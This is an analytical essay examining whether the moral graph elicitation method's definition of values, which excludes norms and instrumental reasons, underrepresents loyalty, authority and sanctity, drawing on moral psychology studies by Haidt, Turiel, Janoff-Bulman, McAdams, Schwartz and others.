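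The study's measure of ideology also took claims on other people into account. Klingefjord and colleagues define a statement as ideological if it aims to justify one social order or political arrangement over another, and their examples of slogans include "Defund the Police" and "Abortion is Murder". They had a language model score participants' opening answers from 1 to 5 for how ideological they were. They prompted the model to look for political slogans that ignore the specifics of the question, attempts to persuade the reader, and "strong normative judgments about the lives of others". They used the scores only for analysis, not to decide whose answers counted.

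The criterion about other people's lives is much broader than the definition. A grandfather who says that children should visit their grandparents every week is judging how other people live, but he isn't defending a political arrangement. His statement might score quite highly under the prompt even though it isn't ideological under the definition.

Whether someone makes claims on others is also independent of their motive. A man may find that caring for his ageing parents is a large part of what makes his life good, and also think his brothers should help. That expectation does not make his own reasons any less constitutive. Conversely, someone can do what the neighbours expect purely to avoid trouble, without wanting anything from anyone else.

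### Three people who keep the Sabbath

The tests are easier to tell apart when the behaviour is the same. Ruth, Daniel and Miriam all keep the Jewish Sabbath and do no work from sunset on Friday to nightfall on Saturday. Ruth does it because her neighbours would talk if they saw her driving to the shops. Daniel finds the day part of a good life, with long meals, unhurried conversation and time that nobody else can claim. Miriam believes that God commands it, and she keeps it even in weeks when she doesn't find it meaningful.

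In *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, Edelman suggests several questions for telling constitutive policies from instrumental ones. He designed them for attentional policies, but they can be adapted to the Sabbath without much trouble:

| Question | Ruth | Daniel | Miriam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why do you keep the day? | To avoid gossip | For many benefits, some of which he is still discovering | Because God commands it |
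| If that reason disappeared, would you stop and feel better off? | Yes | No, because other reasons would remain | She might stop, but she might not feel better off |
| Would you let a clone do it for you? | Gladly | No | No, because the command is addressed to her |
| While you keep it, do you check whether it is achieving something? | Yes, she wants the neighbours to notice | No | No |

Ruth's answers are all instrumental. She monitors one outcome and would be happy to reach it some other way. The definition excludes her, which is hard to object to because she would say herself that she doesn't care about the Sabbath. Daniel's answers are all constitutive, so the definition includes him. His values card might list moments when conversation slows down or opportunities to be with his family without interruption.

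Edelman writes that in his experience these conditions "almost always coincide". For Miriam they don't. Like Ruth, she gives a single reason and her observance depends on it. Like Daniel, she wouldn't hand the day over to anyone else, and she isn't monitoring a result. Her justification is neither a chain nor a star, because it makes no prediction about what keeping the Sabbath will bring about. (If she kept it to earn a reward in the next life, she would have a chain, and her case would be much closer to Ruth's.)

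Whether Miriam has a value depends on the wording. Klingefjord and colleagues explain "not merely instrumental" as including anything the chooser wants to "uphold, honor, or cherish". Miriam honours the Sabbath, so she qualifies. Their formal definition requires that attending to something be part of living well. She meets this if living well includes living as God requires, but not if it means having a life that feels fuller to her. Edelman earlier described values as things that feel right and meaningful when you do them, and Miriam doesn't fit that description in any week when the Sabbath feels like a chore. People can come to experience a duty as their own, and Miriam may sometimes do so, but she would say this isn't why she keeps the Sabbath.

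Apart from her motive, the form of her rule is also an obstacle. A value has to consist of attentional policies, which Edelman distinguishes from ordinary policies like taking out the rubbish on Tuesdays. "Do no work on the Sabbath" looks more like an ordinary policy, because it settles what she will do without directing her attention to anything. Carla, a character in the textbook chapter, is open with her friends so automatically that she no longer pays attention to it. Edelman accepts that the method would miss her openness even though it matters to her. He isn't very worried, because for every Carla there will be someone who still has to attend to being open, so the value will turn up across a whole population.

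That is a good answer for Carla, since the other person values openness in much the same way. It is a worse answer for Miriam because Daniel takes her place, and a card about slow conversation and family time leaves out her reason for keeping the day.

### What the method takes from Charles Taylor

Klingefjord and colleagues attribute their starting definition to Taylor's 1977 essay "What Is Human Agency?". Taylor argues that people weigh their desires against one another and also judge the desires themselves, as noble or base, courageous or cowardly. Someone who badly wants revenge may still think the wish is petty, and that judgement still holds when the wish gets stronger. Taylor calls this strong evaluation. People don't regard the standards they use to judge their desires as just another thing they happen to want.

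Klingefjord and colleagues define a meaningful choice as one in which a person sees the options as higher or lower, virtuous or vicious, and not only as more or less useful. When participants begin with a slogan, the chatbot asks them about choices like these.

Taylor's idea of strong evaluation is broader than the method's definition of a value. In *Sources of the Self* (1989), he distinguishes three axes of moral thinking: what we owe to other people, what makes a life full, and what gives us dignity. Strong evaluation belongs to all three. The requirement that a value be "part of living well" fits the question of a full life better than it fits obligations. Miriam's belief that the Sabbath binds her is clearly a strong evaluation in Taylor's sense, because it overrides whatever she would rather do on a Saturday. It becomes unclear whether her belief counts as a value only when the method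 turns his idea into constitutive attentional policies.

Another of Taylor's essays, "Irreducibly Social Goods", raises a different problem. It is in *Philosophical Arguments* (1995), the same collection that Klingefjord and colleagues cite for their account of moral learning. Taylor argues against welfarism, which judges a state of affairs by adding up how good it is for each individual. Welfarists can easily account for something like a flood barrier. People have to build it together only because it would be too expensive to build alone, and each household gets its own benefit from staying dry.

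Taylor thinks some goods can't be divided up like this. One kind is a culture, which makes certain actions, feelings and ways of life possible. Another kind, such as friendship, exists only because people share an understanding that it is valuable. If two people each enjoy the other's company but neither knows that the other does, they don't yet have a friendship, and adding their separate enjoyment together won't produce one.

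The Sabbath is partly this kind of good. Daniel could rest alone on a Saturday in a town where nobody had heard of the Sabbath, but he would just be taking a day off. What he values depends on other people resting too, and on everyone understanding why.

A values card can record some of this, and could list moments when the whole street goes quiet as something to look for. But a card describes what one person attends to, and the moral graph combines people's cards by merging similar ones. If 500 people produced Daniel's card, the graph would show that 500 people value the same thing, but not that they value it as something they have together or that each of them needs the others to take part. This also makes the test about claims on other people look less neutral. When a good is shared, asking a person to set aside what they want from others removes part of the good itself, not just a moral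 judgement they have added to it.

Edelman thinks shared goods matter. One of his complaints about measuring people's preferences by their choices is that it misses the desire of a man who wants to move to another city, but only if his friends move too. He told Clearer Thinking that markets serve individual desires better than collective ones, which he considers a serious fault. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a later proposal, models norms alongside values and aims to represent collective goods. The 2024 method has difficulty with shared goods because its format can record each person's part in one but not the fact that people share it.

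Taylor's argument doesn't single out loyalty, authority and sanctity, either. Friendship is an irreducibly social good, and so is a community in which people treat one another as equals. A values card could leave out as much for someone who cares about fairness as for someone who cares about the Sabbath.

### Does the definition exclude binding values by their content?

Separating values from norms mostly doesn't filter out loyalty, authority and sanctity. Ruth and Daniel do the same thing on a Saturday, but the definition admits only one of them. It treats the individualizing foundations the same way. Under this definition, a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because cheated customers wouldn't come back doesn't have fairness as a value.

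Klingefjord and Edelman also treat several binding concerns as possible values. In an appendix on ideology, Klingefjord and colleagues say that people sometimes adopt an ideology because they value sharing a cause with others, which is close to loyalty. One card from their study is titled "Religious Adherence". In Edelman's academic draft, a mother named Janet takes a miserable job because it is the only way to feed her children. She says she believes in taking responsibility for her family, and Edelman is willing to count this as a value.

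But he wants to know whether it guided Janet's search for work. If it did, he would expect her to have considered many ways to take responsibility. If she was looking for any job that would feed her children, he would attribute her choice to external pressure. I don't think looking for any such job shows that she was acting under external pressure, because a strong sense of duty can narrow a search just as effectively. Janet may have looked only for wages because she thought her children's meals came before everything else, including more fulfilling ways to be a responsible mother.

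Authority is the hardest case, because respect for it depends partly on why a person obeys. If a son follows his father's advice only after deciding that it is wise, he is treating his father as a good adviser. Many people understand respect for authority to mean that the father's word sometimes settles the question even when the son can't see the point. A definition that admits only what a person independently finds to be part of living well can include the son's trust in his father's judgement. It can't easily include his willingness to obey without being persuaded, which is what some people mean by respect for authority.

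Loyalty and sanctity have less of this problem. People can notice when a friend needs defending or when a place calls for reverence, and both fit on a values card. Loyalty and sanctity are harder to fit on a card when someone holds them as Miriam holds the Sabbath, as requirements that apply whether or not they add anything to her life. Care would be just as hard to fit for a person who thinks that cruelty to animals is forbidden and has nothing more to say about it. The definition disadvantages the binding foundations as a group only if people hold them in Ruth's or Miriam's way more often than they hold care and fairness that way.

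## Are loyalty, authority and sanctity held as shared norms more than care and fairness are?

Communities enforce rules against hitting and cheating as well as rules about sex and respect for elders, so enforcement alone doesn't show that people hold loyalty, authority and sanctity mainly as norms. Psychologists have also studied whether people think a rule applies to everyone, whether they would let others enforce it, and what reasons they give for it. How much loyalty, authority and sanctity look like norms depends on the measure, and on a few measures care looks more like a norm than they do.

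### Moral rules and social conventions

The developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel argues that children sort rules by what happens when someone breaks them. *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (Haidt, Koller and Dias, 1993) explains how this works. If one child hits another, even a young child can see that it hurts, and concludes that hitting is wrong everywhere, even if adults allow it. Turiel calls a rule like this moral. If a boy wears jeans to a school that requires a uniform, nobody gets hurt. Children say he did something wrong, but that it would be fine at a school with different rules. Turiel calls this kind of rule a social convention. Acts that mainly affect the person doing them belong to a personal domain, where society has no right to interfere.

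Turiel limits morality to justice, rights and welfare, so a rule about modest dress would usually count as a convention. But his moral rules are also norms in the sense that moral graph elicitation uses, so his distinction doesn't show that authority and sanctity are mostly norms while care and fairness are something deeper. Communities share the rule against hitting, for example, and punish people who break it. If a participant opened the interview with "Children shouldn't hit each other", the chatbot would have the same reason to look beneath the rule as it would for "Children should obey their parents".

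*Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (Daffara, Padó and Ceron, 2026), a review of how researchers analyse viewpoints in text, also treats care as shared. It describes values as ideals that individuals pursue and morals as judgments that a society shares. Its example of a shared moral principle is that causing harm is wrong.

The anthropologist Richard Shweder challenged Turiel with evidence from India. In 1987, he and two colleagues asked adults and children in the town of Bhubaneswar about food, clothing and the roles of men and women, as well as about harm and injustice. Americans in the comparison group regarded some of the practices as conventions, but all the Indian groups, Brahmin and low-caste, regarded those practices as universal moral obligations. Shweder's team concluded that people in Bhubaneswar made little or no use of the idea of a convention.

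Turiel and his colleagues replied that the Indians and Americans were not really judging the same acts. For example, Americans see a widow eating fish as harmless. People in Bhubaneswar believe that fish stimulates a woman's sexual appetite, and that a widow who eats it will act on her urges and offend her dead husband's spirit. Both groups may agree that it is wrong to insult your spouse and disagree only about the effects of eating fish. Turiel and his colleagues also noted that Shweder had found unusually little conventional thinking among Americans, which suggests that his questions were bad at detecting it.

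Turiel's reply supports using the interview. If the widow avoids fish out of consideration for her husband, she can answer when the chatbot asks what the rule is for. But if she thinks widows simply must not eat fish, she is in the same position as Miriam, who keeps the Sabbath because God commands it.

Care can also be an obligation. Haidt and colleagues cite research by Joan Miller and two co-authors in which the North Americans thought helping friends and strangers was a personal choice, whereas almost all the Indians thought it was a moral obligation. Filtering out obligations could therefore remove more care from interviews in India than from those in the United States.

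### Offensive acts that harm nobody

Haidt and colleagues designed their own study to meet Turiel's objections. They interviewed 360 people in Recife (in Brazil's poor north-east), Porto Alegre (in its wealthier south) and Philadelphia. In each city they recruited 30 adults and 30 children of high social status, and the same numbers of low social status. The high-status adults were university students. The low-status adults included night-school students in Recife, maids and gardeners in Porto Alegre, and passers-by outside a McDonald's in Philadelphia.

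Each interview began with a girl who pushes a boy off a swing and a boy who won't wear his school uniform. The later stories included private acts that Haidt and colleagues expected people to find disrespectful or disgusting:

- A woman cuts up her national flag and cleans the bathroom with it.
- A son breaks a promise to his dying mother that he would visit her grave every week.
- A family eats its dog after a car has killed it.
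- A brother and sister kiss passionately in secret.
- A man has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it. Only adults heard this story.

After each story, the interviewer asked whether the act was wrong and why, whether it hurt anyone, whether it would bother the participant to see it, and whether anyone should stop or punish the person. Finally, participants imagined one country where people often do what the story described and another where they never do, and said whether both customs were fine or one was wrong. Those who thought one custom was wrong were applying the rule to everyone.

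The table shows the percentage of adults in each group who gave each answer. The last two columns are averages across the five offensive stories.

| Adults | Pushing the boy is wrong everywhere | The offensive acts are wrong everywhere | Someone should stop or punish the offensive acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, low status | 83 | 70 | 63 |
| Recife, high status | 50 | 26 | 35 |
| Porto Alegre, low status | 87 | 64 | 57 |
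| Porto Alegre, high status | 60 | 29 | 34 |
| Philadelphia, low status | 87 | 63 | 63 |
| Philadelphia, high status | 67 | 14 | 19 |

In every group, adults were more likely to apply the rule against pushing to everyone than to do the same with rules against the offensive acts, and they were more willing to enforce it. Overall, 89% would stop or punish the girl who pushed, compared with an average of 45% for the offensive acts. If a norm is a rule for everyone that other people may enforce, care was more of a norm for these participants than the binding concerns were.

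That comparison is limited because one story about a child getting hurt can't represent all of care, and none of the stories is a clear case of unfairness. A better test would compare a minor unkindness or a small injustice with a minor act of disrespect.

The study is more informative about how people regard the binding concerns themselves. A convention in Turiel's sense is a rule that people would enforce locally but wouldn't apply to other countries. People most often viewed the school uniform this way, but this view made up only 12% of responses to the offensive acts among adults and children together. In 43% of responses, participants said the act was wrong everywhere and that someone should stop or punish it. These participants were not just thinking about local custom, and since the acts took place in private, they were not worried about gossip either. Their reasons are more like Miriam's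 than those of Ruth, who keeps the Sabbath so that her neighbours won't talk.

Responses to the offensive acts also varied a great deal. Of the adults, 42% thought that breaking the promise to the mother was wrong everywhere, but only 20% would stop or punish the son. For the chicken story, both figures were 64%. Haidt and colleagues ran the study before moral foundations theory existed, so the stories don't map neatly onto its categories. Keeping a promise, for example, could be a matter of fairness as well as loyalty. Still, the results suggest that some sanctity rules are much closer to enforced norms than some family duties.

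The people who condemned the acts do not seem to have done so simply because they noticed more harm. Adults named a victim other than the person in the story in only 13% of cases, and the class differences remained when Haidt and colleagues kept only the cases that participants had called both harmless and bothersome. In the seven groups that condemned the acts most, being bothered matched participants' judgments about other countries 70% of the time, while seeing harm matched them 56% of the time. In the four most permissive groups, seeing harm predicted those judgments better.

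Schein and Gray (2017), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, doubt that people see any wrongs as harmless. In their theory, moral judgment depends on perceiving harm to a vulnerable victim, and people are flexible about what they perceive as harm. The flag story gives them some support, because 12% of adults named a victim other than the woman, usually the country. If others had a similar feeling but didn't think to mention it, a patient interviewer might draw it out. The harmlessness filter cannot rule out such unmentioned feelings, because it relies on what participants said.

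### Country and social class

On average across the groups in the table, low-status adults applied the rules about offensive acts to everyone 43 percentage points more often than high-status adults did. Brazilian adults did so 9 points more often than American adults. Haidt's website says the study found much more variation between social classes than between the two countries.

This summary overstates the result for the children, for whom the same calculation gives a gap of 29 points between the classes and 31 between the countries. One group of children in Philadelphia heard a different story in place of the one about the brother and sister, which the school board would not allow. The effects of class and city both persisted when Haidt and colleagues left that story out.

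The high-status and low-status groups also differed in ways other than status. In Philadelphia, for example, all the high-status participants were White and all the low-status participants were Black. The study therefore can't show whether education, income, religion or something else explains the gap. But it does show that students, whom psychologists often study, can be a poor guide to how other people hold binding concerns.

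The Philadelphia students said that 65% of the offensive acts would bother them, more than students in either Brazilian city said, yet they applied only 14% of their judgments to everyone. Someone can react strongly to degradation without believing in a rule against it, so sanctity does not have to take the form of a norm.

### Prohibitions and positive duties

How hard a concern is to record could also depend on whether it tells people to do something or to refrain. *Proscriptive versus Prescriptive Morality* (Janoff-Bulman, Sheikh and Hepp, 2009) compared the two in seven studies. Participants saw prohibitions as concrete, mandatory and based on duty. They saw positive morality, such as helping, as more abstract and discretionary, and thought it could come from either duty or desire. They gave more blame for breaking a prohibition and more credit for doing good, but gave both kinds of morality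 equal weight.

Positive morality is easier to turn into attentional policies. Someone who wants to be generous has to notice who is struggling and what kind of help would be welcome. Not stealing rarely requires looking out for anything, so a person may go years without thinking about it, even though she would be horrified to find she had stolen something.

This puts the binding foundations at a disadvantage only if they consist mostly of prohibitions. Sanctity rules are often prohibitions, as with food taboos and rules about sex. But the binding foundations also include duties to act, such as honouring your parents, defending a friend and visiting a grave. Care and fairness, meanwhile, include some of the most familiar prohibitions, such as those against violence and cheating. Some rules can be stated as either a prohibition or a duty, and Janoff-Bulman and colleagues accept that "do not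 lie" and "tell the truth" may be essentially equivalent.

Their findings therefore predict trouble for many sanctity rules and for the part of care that consists of not harming people, but less trouble for loyalty, which often requires people to do something. The seven studies compared prohibitions with positive duties, not one foundation with another, so this prediction depends on which rules one counts as prohibitions. We also can't infer how people behave from their judgments about prohibitions. According to *Is Thou Shalt Not > Thou Shalt?*, an abstract for an August 2026 conference, existing research has not clearly established that prohibitions influence behaviour more than positive duties do.

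### Rules for a whole group

The case for treating binding concerns as norms is strongest in a later model, which Janoff-Bulman and Carnes (2016), in *Social Justice and Social Order*, use to sort moral motives by whom they concern:

| | Oneself | Another person | The group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Self-restraint | Not harming | Social order |
| Positive duty | Industriousness | Helping and fairness | Social justice |

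Janoff-Bulman and Carnes place loyalty, authority and sanctity under social order, which protects the group through strict conformity to its norms. They class helping, fairness and not harming as interpersonal, because these concern how someone treats another identifiable person. On this account, loyalty, authority and sanctity regulate a group, whereas care and fairness regulate one's own conduct. An interview that starts with what people want from their own lives would then suit care and fairness much better than the other three.

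The model fits some binding concerns better than others. A son's loyalty to his mother is a relationship with one person, and a rule about drinking can be about someone's own body. When a binding concern takes one of these forms, the interviewer can ask about something personal.

Social justice is also about the group. Janoff-Bulman and Carnes distinguish it from ordinary fairness, which depends on what a particular person deserves. Social justice concerns how a society distributes resources among its members, whoever they are. They tested the model on 311 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online task marketplace. More conservative participants scored higher on social order (a standardized coefficient of 0.55) and lower on social justice (−0.65). Political orientation was not significantly related to the other four motives.

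A method that sets aside rules for a whole society would therefore remove plenty from liberals' answers too. "The rich should support the poor" is as much a rule for society as "People should respect tradition". This would be true even if social justice already falls under care and fairness, as the psychologist Jesse Graham has argued, because care and fairness would then also contain rules for a whole group. If Janoff-Bulman and Carnes are right instead, comparing binding concerns with care and fairness leaves out the group norms that liberals care about most.

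### What the questionnaires ask

Some of the contrast between personal and group morality may come from how researchers word their questions. In the scale that Janoff-Bulman and Carnes used, the sample item for helping and fairness is about what the respondent tries to do ("When someone does me a favor, I try particularly hard to return the favor"). The sample item for social order is about how everyone should live (in a good society, "there must be very little deviation from behaviors viewed as appropriate").

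If the wording were reversed, a loyalty item might read "I try particularly hard to stand by my family", and a fairness item might read "A good society must allow very little cheating". Loyalty would then look personal, and fairness would look like a norm. Researchers would have to ask about each concern in both forms to find out how much of the difference comes from the concern itself.

Even within the scale, care can sound impersonal. The sample item for not harming, "It is always wrong to kill another human being", states a universal rule.

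The Moral Foundations Questionnaire uses general statements for both groups of foundations. "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn" is a rule for everyone. "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue" and "Compassion for those who are suffering is the most crucial virtue" have almost the same form, though the statement about compassion is stronger. A person could agree with any of these because they find living that way meaningful, because they think everyone has a duty to live that way, or both.

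The relevance part of the questionnaire doesn't separate these reasons either, because respondents rate only how much a consideration matters. A high score for either care or authority therefore doesn't show whether the person holds the concern as a value or as a norm.

### Rules for everyone and rules for one's own group

Asking about foreign customs is an imperfect test of how widely people think loyalty applies. Someone may believe that everyone should be loyal to their own country, which is a universal rule that a Brazilian and an American would follow differently. If that person says other countries can treat their flags however they like, they may only mean that those countries have other ways to show respect.

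An article from SPSP, the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, also raises the possibility that moral beliefs in general are like norms that influence us only while we remain in a group. It introduces two studies by Carnes, Lickel and Janoff-Bulman (2015), based on the idea that different moral norms matter most in different social situations. A nurse might think mostly about compassion on the ward and loyalty at a family dinner. If people's morality works this way, care is tied to groups too, so that tie doesn't set loyalty and authority apart from it.

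### How large is the difference?

The reasons people gave in Brazil and Philadelphia come closest to what people would tell the chatbot. Haidt and colleagues sorted these reasons using Shweder's later distinction between three kinds of moral talk. The ethics of autonomy is about harm, rights and freedom, the ethics of community is about duty, respect and people's roles, and the ethics of divinity is about purity and sin. They had to add a category for answers that merely restated the rule, such as "Because it's wrong to eat your dog".

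In the three low-status adult groups, 11% to 21% of the reasons restated the rule, and another 29% to 32% were about community. Together, these made up 43% to 50% of all the reasons, compared with 15% to 28% in the high-status groups. Reasons about community are not all impersonal obligations, since people can cherish their country or family, but an interviewer can record almost nothing when someone only restates the rule. The reasons people did give were not always their real ones. One child who condemned cutting up the flag suggested, hesitantly, that it might block the drain.

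Haidt and colleagues analysed these reasons only for the offensive acts, not for pushing the boy off the swing. "Because you're not supposed to push people" would be a natural answer there, so we can't calculate how much more often people hold binding concerns as bare rules.

The evidence supports a modest difference at most. Loyalty, authority and sanctity may more often rest on a duty or a rule with no further purpose, especially outside universities, but care is at least as likely to be treated as a rule for everyone. The differences between social classes are clearer than any difference between the foundations. If the same is true today, an interview that filters out norms could affect people with less education more than conservatives as a group. Comparing Republicans with Democrats in the 500-person study could easily miss an effect that depends on class.

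## Can a duty be a personal source of meaning?

Many people treat loyalty, authority and sanctity as their own values, even when their community also enforces them. Religious conservatives in the United States bring up all three when they explain how their faith and morals developed. People in India can be just as satisfied with helping a friend when others strongly expect it as when they don't. The chatbot can record a duty that has become part of someone's idea of a good life, so moral graph elicitation need not lose it. These cases also count against Edelman's argument that people comply with enforced rules for strategic reasons.

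### Life stories of religious Americans

The psychologist Dan McAdams studies the stories people tell about their own lives. In *Family metaphors and moral intuitions* (2008), he and his colleagues analysed life-story interviews with 128 highly religious and politically active adults, comparing conservatives with liberals.

They looked at two parts of each interview. One part covered 12 key scenes from the participant's life, which in this kind of interview are usually episodes such as a high point, a low point or a turning point. The researchers used the scenes to test the linguist George Lakoff's theory that conservatives picture society as a family with a strict father and liberals picture it as a family with nurturing parents. Conservatives did tend to describe authority figures as strict enforcers of moral rules, and to say that an experience had taught them self-discipline. Liberals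 more often said they had learned empathy or openness. But liberals were no more likely than conservatives to describe nurturing authority figures, although the researchers had expected them to be, based on Lakoff's theory.

In the other part, participants talked at length about how their religious faith and personal morality had developed. The researchers coded these accounts for the moral foundations. Conservatives put more emphasis on respect for social hierarchy, allegiance to their groups and the purity or sanctity of the self, while liberals put more on harm and fairness.

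In a passage quoted in Mockingbird's *Partisan Narratives (and Cruel Choirmasters) in an Election Season* (2016), Haidt says these are the same patterns he and his colleagues had found with questionnaires. The agreement is reassuring because people telling a life story have to bring up authority themselves and explain what it has to do with them, while on a questionnaire they can endorse it by agreeing with a sentence a psychologist wrote.

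Conservatives emphasise sanctity when explaining their own moral development, which would be odd if they held it only as a rule for others. The chatbot asks for similar personal material: a story about a time when the participant lived by a value, or a description of someone they admire. Asking for such material therefore doesn't exclude binding concerns.

The life-story study still only partly tests the interview. McAdams and colleagues found the binding foundations in the discussion of faith and morality, but the chatbot asks for an episode, which is closer to the key scenes. In those scenes, conservatives tended to describe strict authority figures and lessons in self-discipline. The Inspiring Discipline card from the parenting scenario shows that such a lesson can end up on a values card, but it isn't clear that a card about discipline expresses respect for authority.

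The two interviews also differ in what happens to the answers. McAdams and colleagues coded what people had said, while the chatbot keeps asking questions and turns the answers into attentional policies. A concern could appear in a participant's story and be missing from the card. To check for this, researchers could give both interviews to the same people and have coders who don't know the participants' politics compare each person's story with their card.

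The participants were also unusual, because highly religious and politically active people have probably had a lot of practice explaining their beliefs. People who only restate a rule, as some did in Brazil and Philadelphia, would give the chatbot much less information.

### Moral events in daily life

In *Morality in everyday life*, Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2014) asked people about the past hour rather than their whole lives. They recruited 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada, aged 18 to 68, and sent signals to their smartphones five times a day for three days. Each time, participants said whether they had done something moral or immoral in that hour, been the target of such an act, witnessed one or learned about one. If so, they described it in their own words.

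The participants sent 13,240 reports, and 28.9% of them mentioned a moral or immoral event. The researchers sorted these events into the five original foundations, a proposed sixth one for liberty, and two categories that they added because the answers called for them:

| What the event was about | Share of moral and immoral events (%) |
|---|---|
| Care or harm | 50.6 |
| Fairness | 13.9 |
| Honesty | 12.8 |
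| Authority | 5.6 |
| Sanctity | 5.2 |
| Loyalty | 4.8 |
| Self-discipline | 3.8 |
| Liberty | 3.3 |

Together, the binding concerns (loyalty, authority and sanctity) made up 15.6% of events, and the individualizing concerns (care and fairness) made up 64.5%. People mention binding concerns without being prompted by a questionnaire, but they mention individualizing ones about four times as often.

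This is a useful baseline for moral graph elicitation. If a moral graph contains few binding values, the interview may have filtered them out, or participants may have brought up few of them. The exact percentages won't carry over to a question about abortion or parenting, where the topic makes some concerns more likely to come up. But they do show that it would be wrong to expect equal numbers of cards for each foundation.

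The baseline may be too low, though, because the question was about events. Sanctity includes many prohibitions, and people mostly keep them by abstaining. Someone who doesn't eat pork has nothing to report after an ordinary lunch, unlike someone who has carried a neighbour's shopping upstairs. The chatbot's request for a story about living by a value has the same weakness.

Conservatives mentioned events about loyalty, authority and sanctity more often than liberals did, and liberals mentioned fairness, liberty and honesty more often. The differences for loyalty and sanctity were among the most reliable, and the difference for authority was less reliable. Overall, the differences were small. The association between politics and the content of events was 0.18, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), and Hofmann and colleagues describe the differences as a matter of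 nuance. The pattern largely remained when they accounted for how religious people were. Linda Skitka, one of the researchers, told UIC Today, in *Morality not tied to religious beliefs, study finds*, that liberals and conservatives were both very concerned about authority, harm, fairness and honesty.

The study also measured meaning fairly directly, by asking participants with each report whether their life had a clear sense of purpose at that moment. They also rated how happy they were. Being treated well or badly by someone else made the largest difference to happiness, but sense of purpose depended most on whether the participants themselves had done something moral or immoral. Doing the right thing can therefore go with a sense of purpose even when it isn't what makes people happiest, as someone with a tiring family duty might expect.

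But that result combines all kinds of moral acts, and care accounts for an especially large share of the good ones. It doesn't show that obeying a parent or keeping a religious rule gives people as much purpose as helping a stranger. Hofmann and colleagues have made their data available, so someone could calculate the effect for each foundation, although the data may include too few acts of loyalty, authority and sanctity for a precise estimate.

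### Tradition, conformity and security

Psychologists have another way of studying attachment to custom and order, which treats them as personal values from the start. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines values as broad goals that serve as guiding principles in people's lives. His original theory, from 1992, has ten of them, and he groups three together as conservation values:

- **Tradition** means respecting and accepting the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion.
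- **Conformity** means holding back from actions that would upset other people or violate social expectations.
- **Security** means the safety and stability of oneself, one's relationships and society.

In one of Schwartz's questionnaires, respondents read short descriptions of people and say how much each person is like them. One describes someone who tries to follow the customs handed down by their family or religion. A respondent who says this person is very much like them is describing their own life, whether or not they think everyone else should follow tradition too.

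Other descriptions are less personal. One conformity description is of someone who believes that people should do as they are told and follow rules even when nobody is watching, which is a view about how everyone should behave. Another is of someone who wants to avoid doing anything people would say is wrong. Ruth, who keeps the Sabbath to avoid gossip, could truthfully say this person is very much like her. A high conformity score can therefore come from a personal value, a norm or a wish to stay out of trouble.

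Schwartz puts loyalty to friends under benevolence, which is about the welfare of people one is close to, rather than under the conservation values. When Schwartz and Anat Bardi compared many countries in 2001, people typically rated benevolence among the most important values and tradition among the least, with conformity and security in between. Loyalty to people one knows may therefore be as easy to express in the interview as kindness. Loyalty to a nation or a church could be harder to express, since benevolence doesn't cover it.

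Given Schwartz's work, it is hard to argue that tradition can't be a personal value. The work is weaker evidence on whether a person could put tradition on a values card, because respondents only have to recognise themselves in a description, while in the interview they have to say what they look for when they choose.

### From pressure to endorsement

Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, explains how a rule that other people impose can become one's own. They call this process internalisation. The theory distinguishes several kinds of motivation, according to how far a person has accepted the reason for acting. Suppose that Tom phones his mother every Sunday:

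| Kind of motivation | Why Tom phones | Does his reason fit the method's definition of a value? |
|---|---|---|
| External regulation | His sister will complain if he doesn't | No |
| Introjection | He would feel guilty or ashamed | Probably not, if he only wants to avoid the feeling |
| Identification | He agrees that keeping in touch with one's parents is important | Yes, if he sees it as part of living well |
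| Integration | Being a good son is part of who he is, and it fits with his other commitments | Yes |

Deci and Ryan have a separate category, intrinsic motivation, for things people do because they find them interesting or enjoyable. Tom could fully endorse the duty to phone his mother and still find the calls dull.

This weakens Edelman's inference from enforcement to strategic compliance. Tom's sister might complain about a missed call whichever row of the table he is in. When he was 20, her complaints may have been the only reason he phoned. At 50 he might phone because he wants to be that kind of son, though she would still complain if he didn't. The enforcement is the same at both ages, so we can't infer his reason from it.

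The strict authority figures in the conservative life stories may have started something similar. A woman might say she came to take pride in doing things properly because a teacher punished her for careless work. McAdams and colleagues report the strict figures and the lessons in self-discipline as separate findings, so their study doesn't show that one led to the other. But if people do tell stories like this, enforcement is part of how they explain where a value came from.

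Introjection causes the opposite problem for the argument. If Tom phones only to avoid guilt, nobody is enforcing the duty, but he still hasn't made it his own. The chatbot can't identify this motive just by asking whether he would feel guilty about missing a call, because people also feel guilty when they break rules they wholeheartedly accept. In the daily-life study, religious participants reported more guilt than others about the wrong things they had done, and also more pride and gratitude about the good things. A better question is whether Tom would be glad to stop phoning if the guilt disappeared.

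Tripathi (2018) explains that autonomy, in Deci and Ryan's self-determination theory, means organising one's own experience and acting consistently with one's personal values and interests. It doesn't require independence from other people, so a person can obey autonomously if they endorse the obedience. Deci and Ryan believe that everyone needs autonomy, whatever their culture, though Tripathi notes that most of the supporting experiments took place in Western settings. That leaves open how often people elsewhere come to endorse what others expect of them.

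### Expected help in India, the United States and China

Joan Miller's earlier research found that Indians were more likely than North Americans to regard helping as an obligation. She later asked how people feel about such obligations. *Culture and the role of choice in agency* (Miller, Das and Chakravarthy, 2011) reports three studies with American and Indian adults. The researchers compared helping a friend when others strongly expect it with helping when they expect it only weakly, and views of helping family with views of helping strangers. They also gave participants a scale based on self-determination theory.

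These comparisons come close to testing Edelman's argument. If social enforcement makes people comply for strategic reasons, they should feel less free and less satisfied when others strongly expect them to help. The Americans associated strongly expected help with less satisfaction and choice, while the Indians associated helping with equal satisfaction and choice whether or not it was strongly expected. Among the Indians, but not the Americans, people who saw stronger expectations to help family and friends also tended to see more satisfaction and choice in helping.

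The results suggest that the effect of enforcement on people's motives depends on whether they have learned to see an expectation as opposed to their own wishes. If enforcement alone caused the effect, it should also appear in India. *A Cultural Psychology of Agency*, an overview of this research, describes how Indians tend to see helping others as a duty that comes with a role, and report high satisfaction both when they act autonomously and when they do what others expect.

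Families may pass these attitudes on. *Culture and the development of views of agency* compares American and Indian storybooks. Only the American books showed characters with negative emotions more often when they did what others expected than when they acted spontaneously. In a second study, with 120 participants, American parents saw social expectations as incompatible with agency, while Indian parents saw them as compatible.

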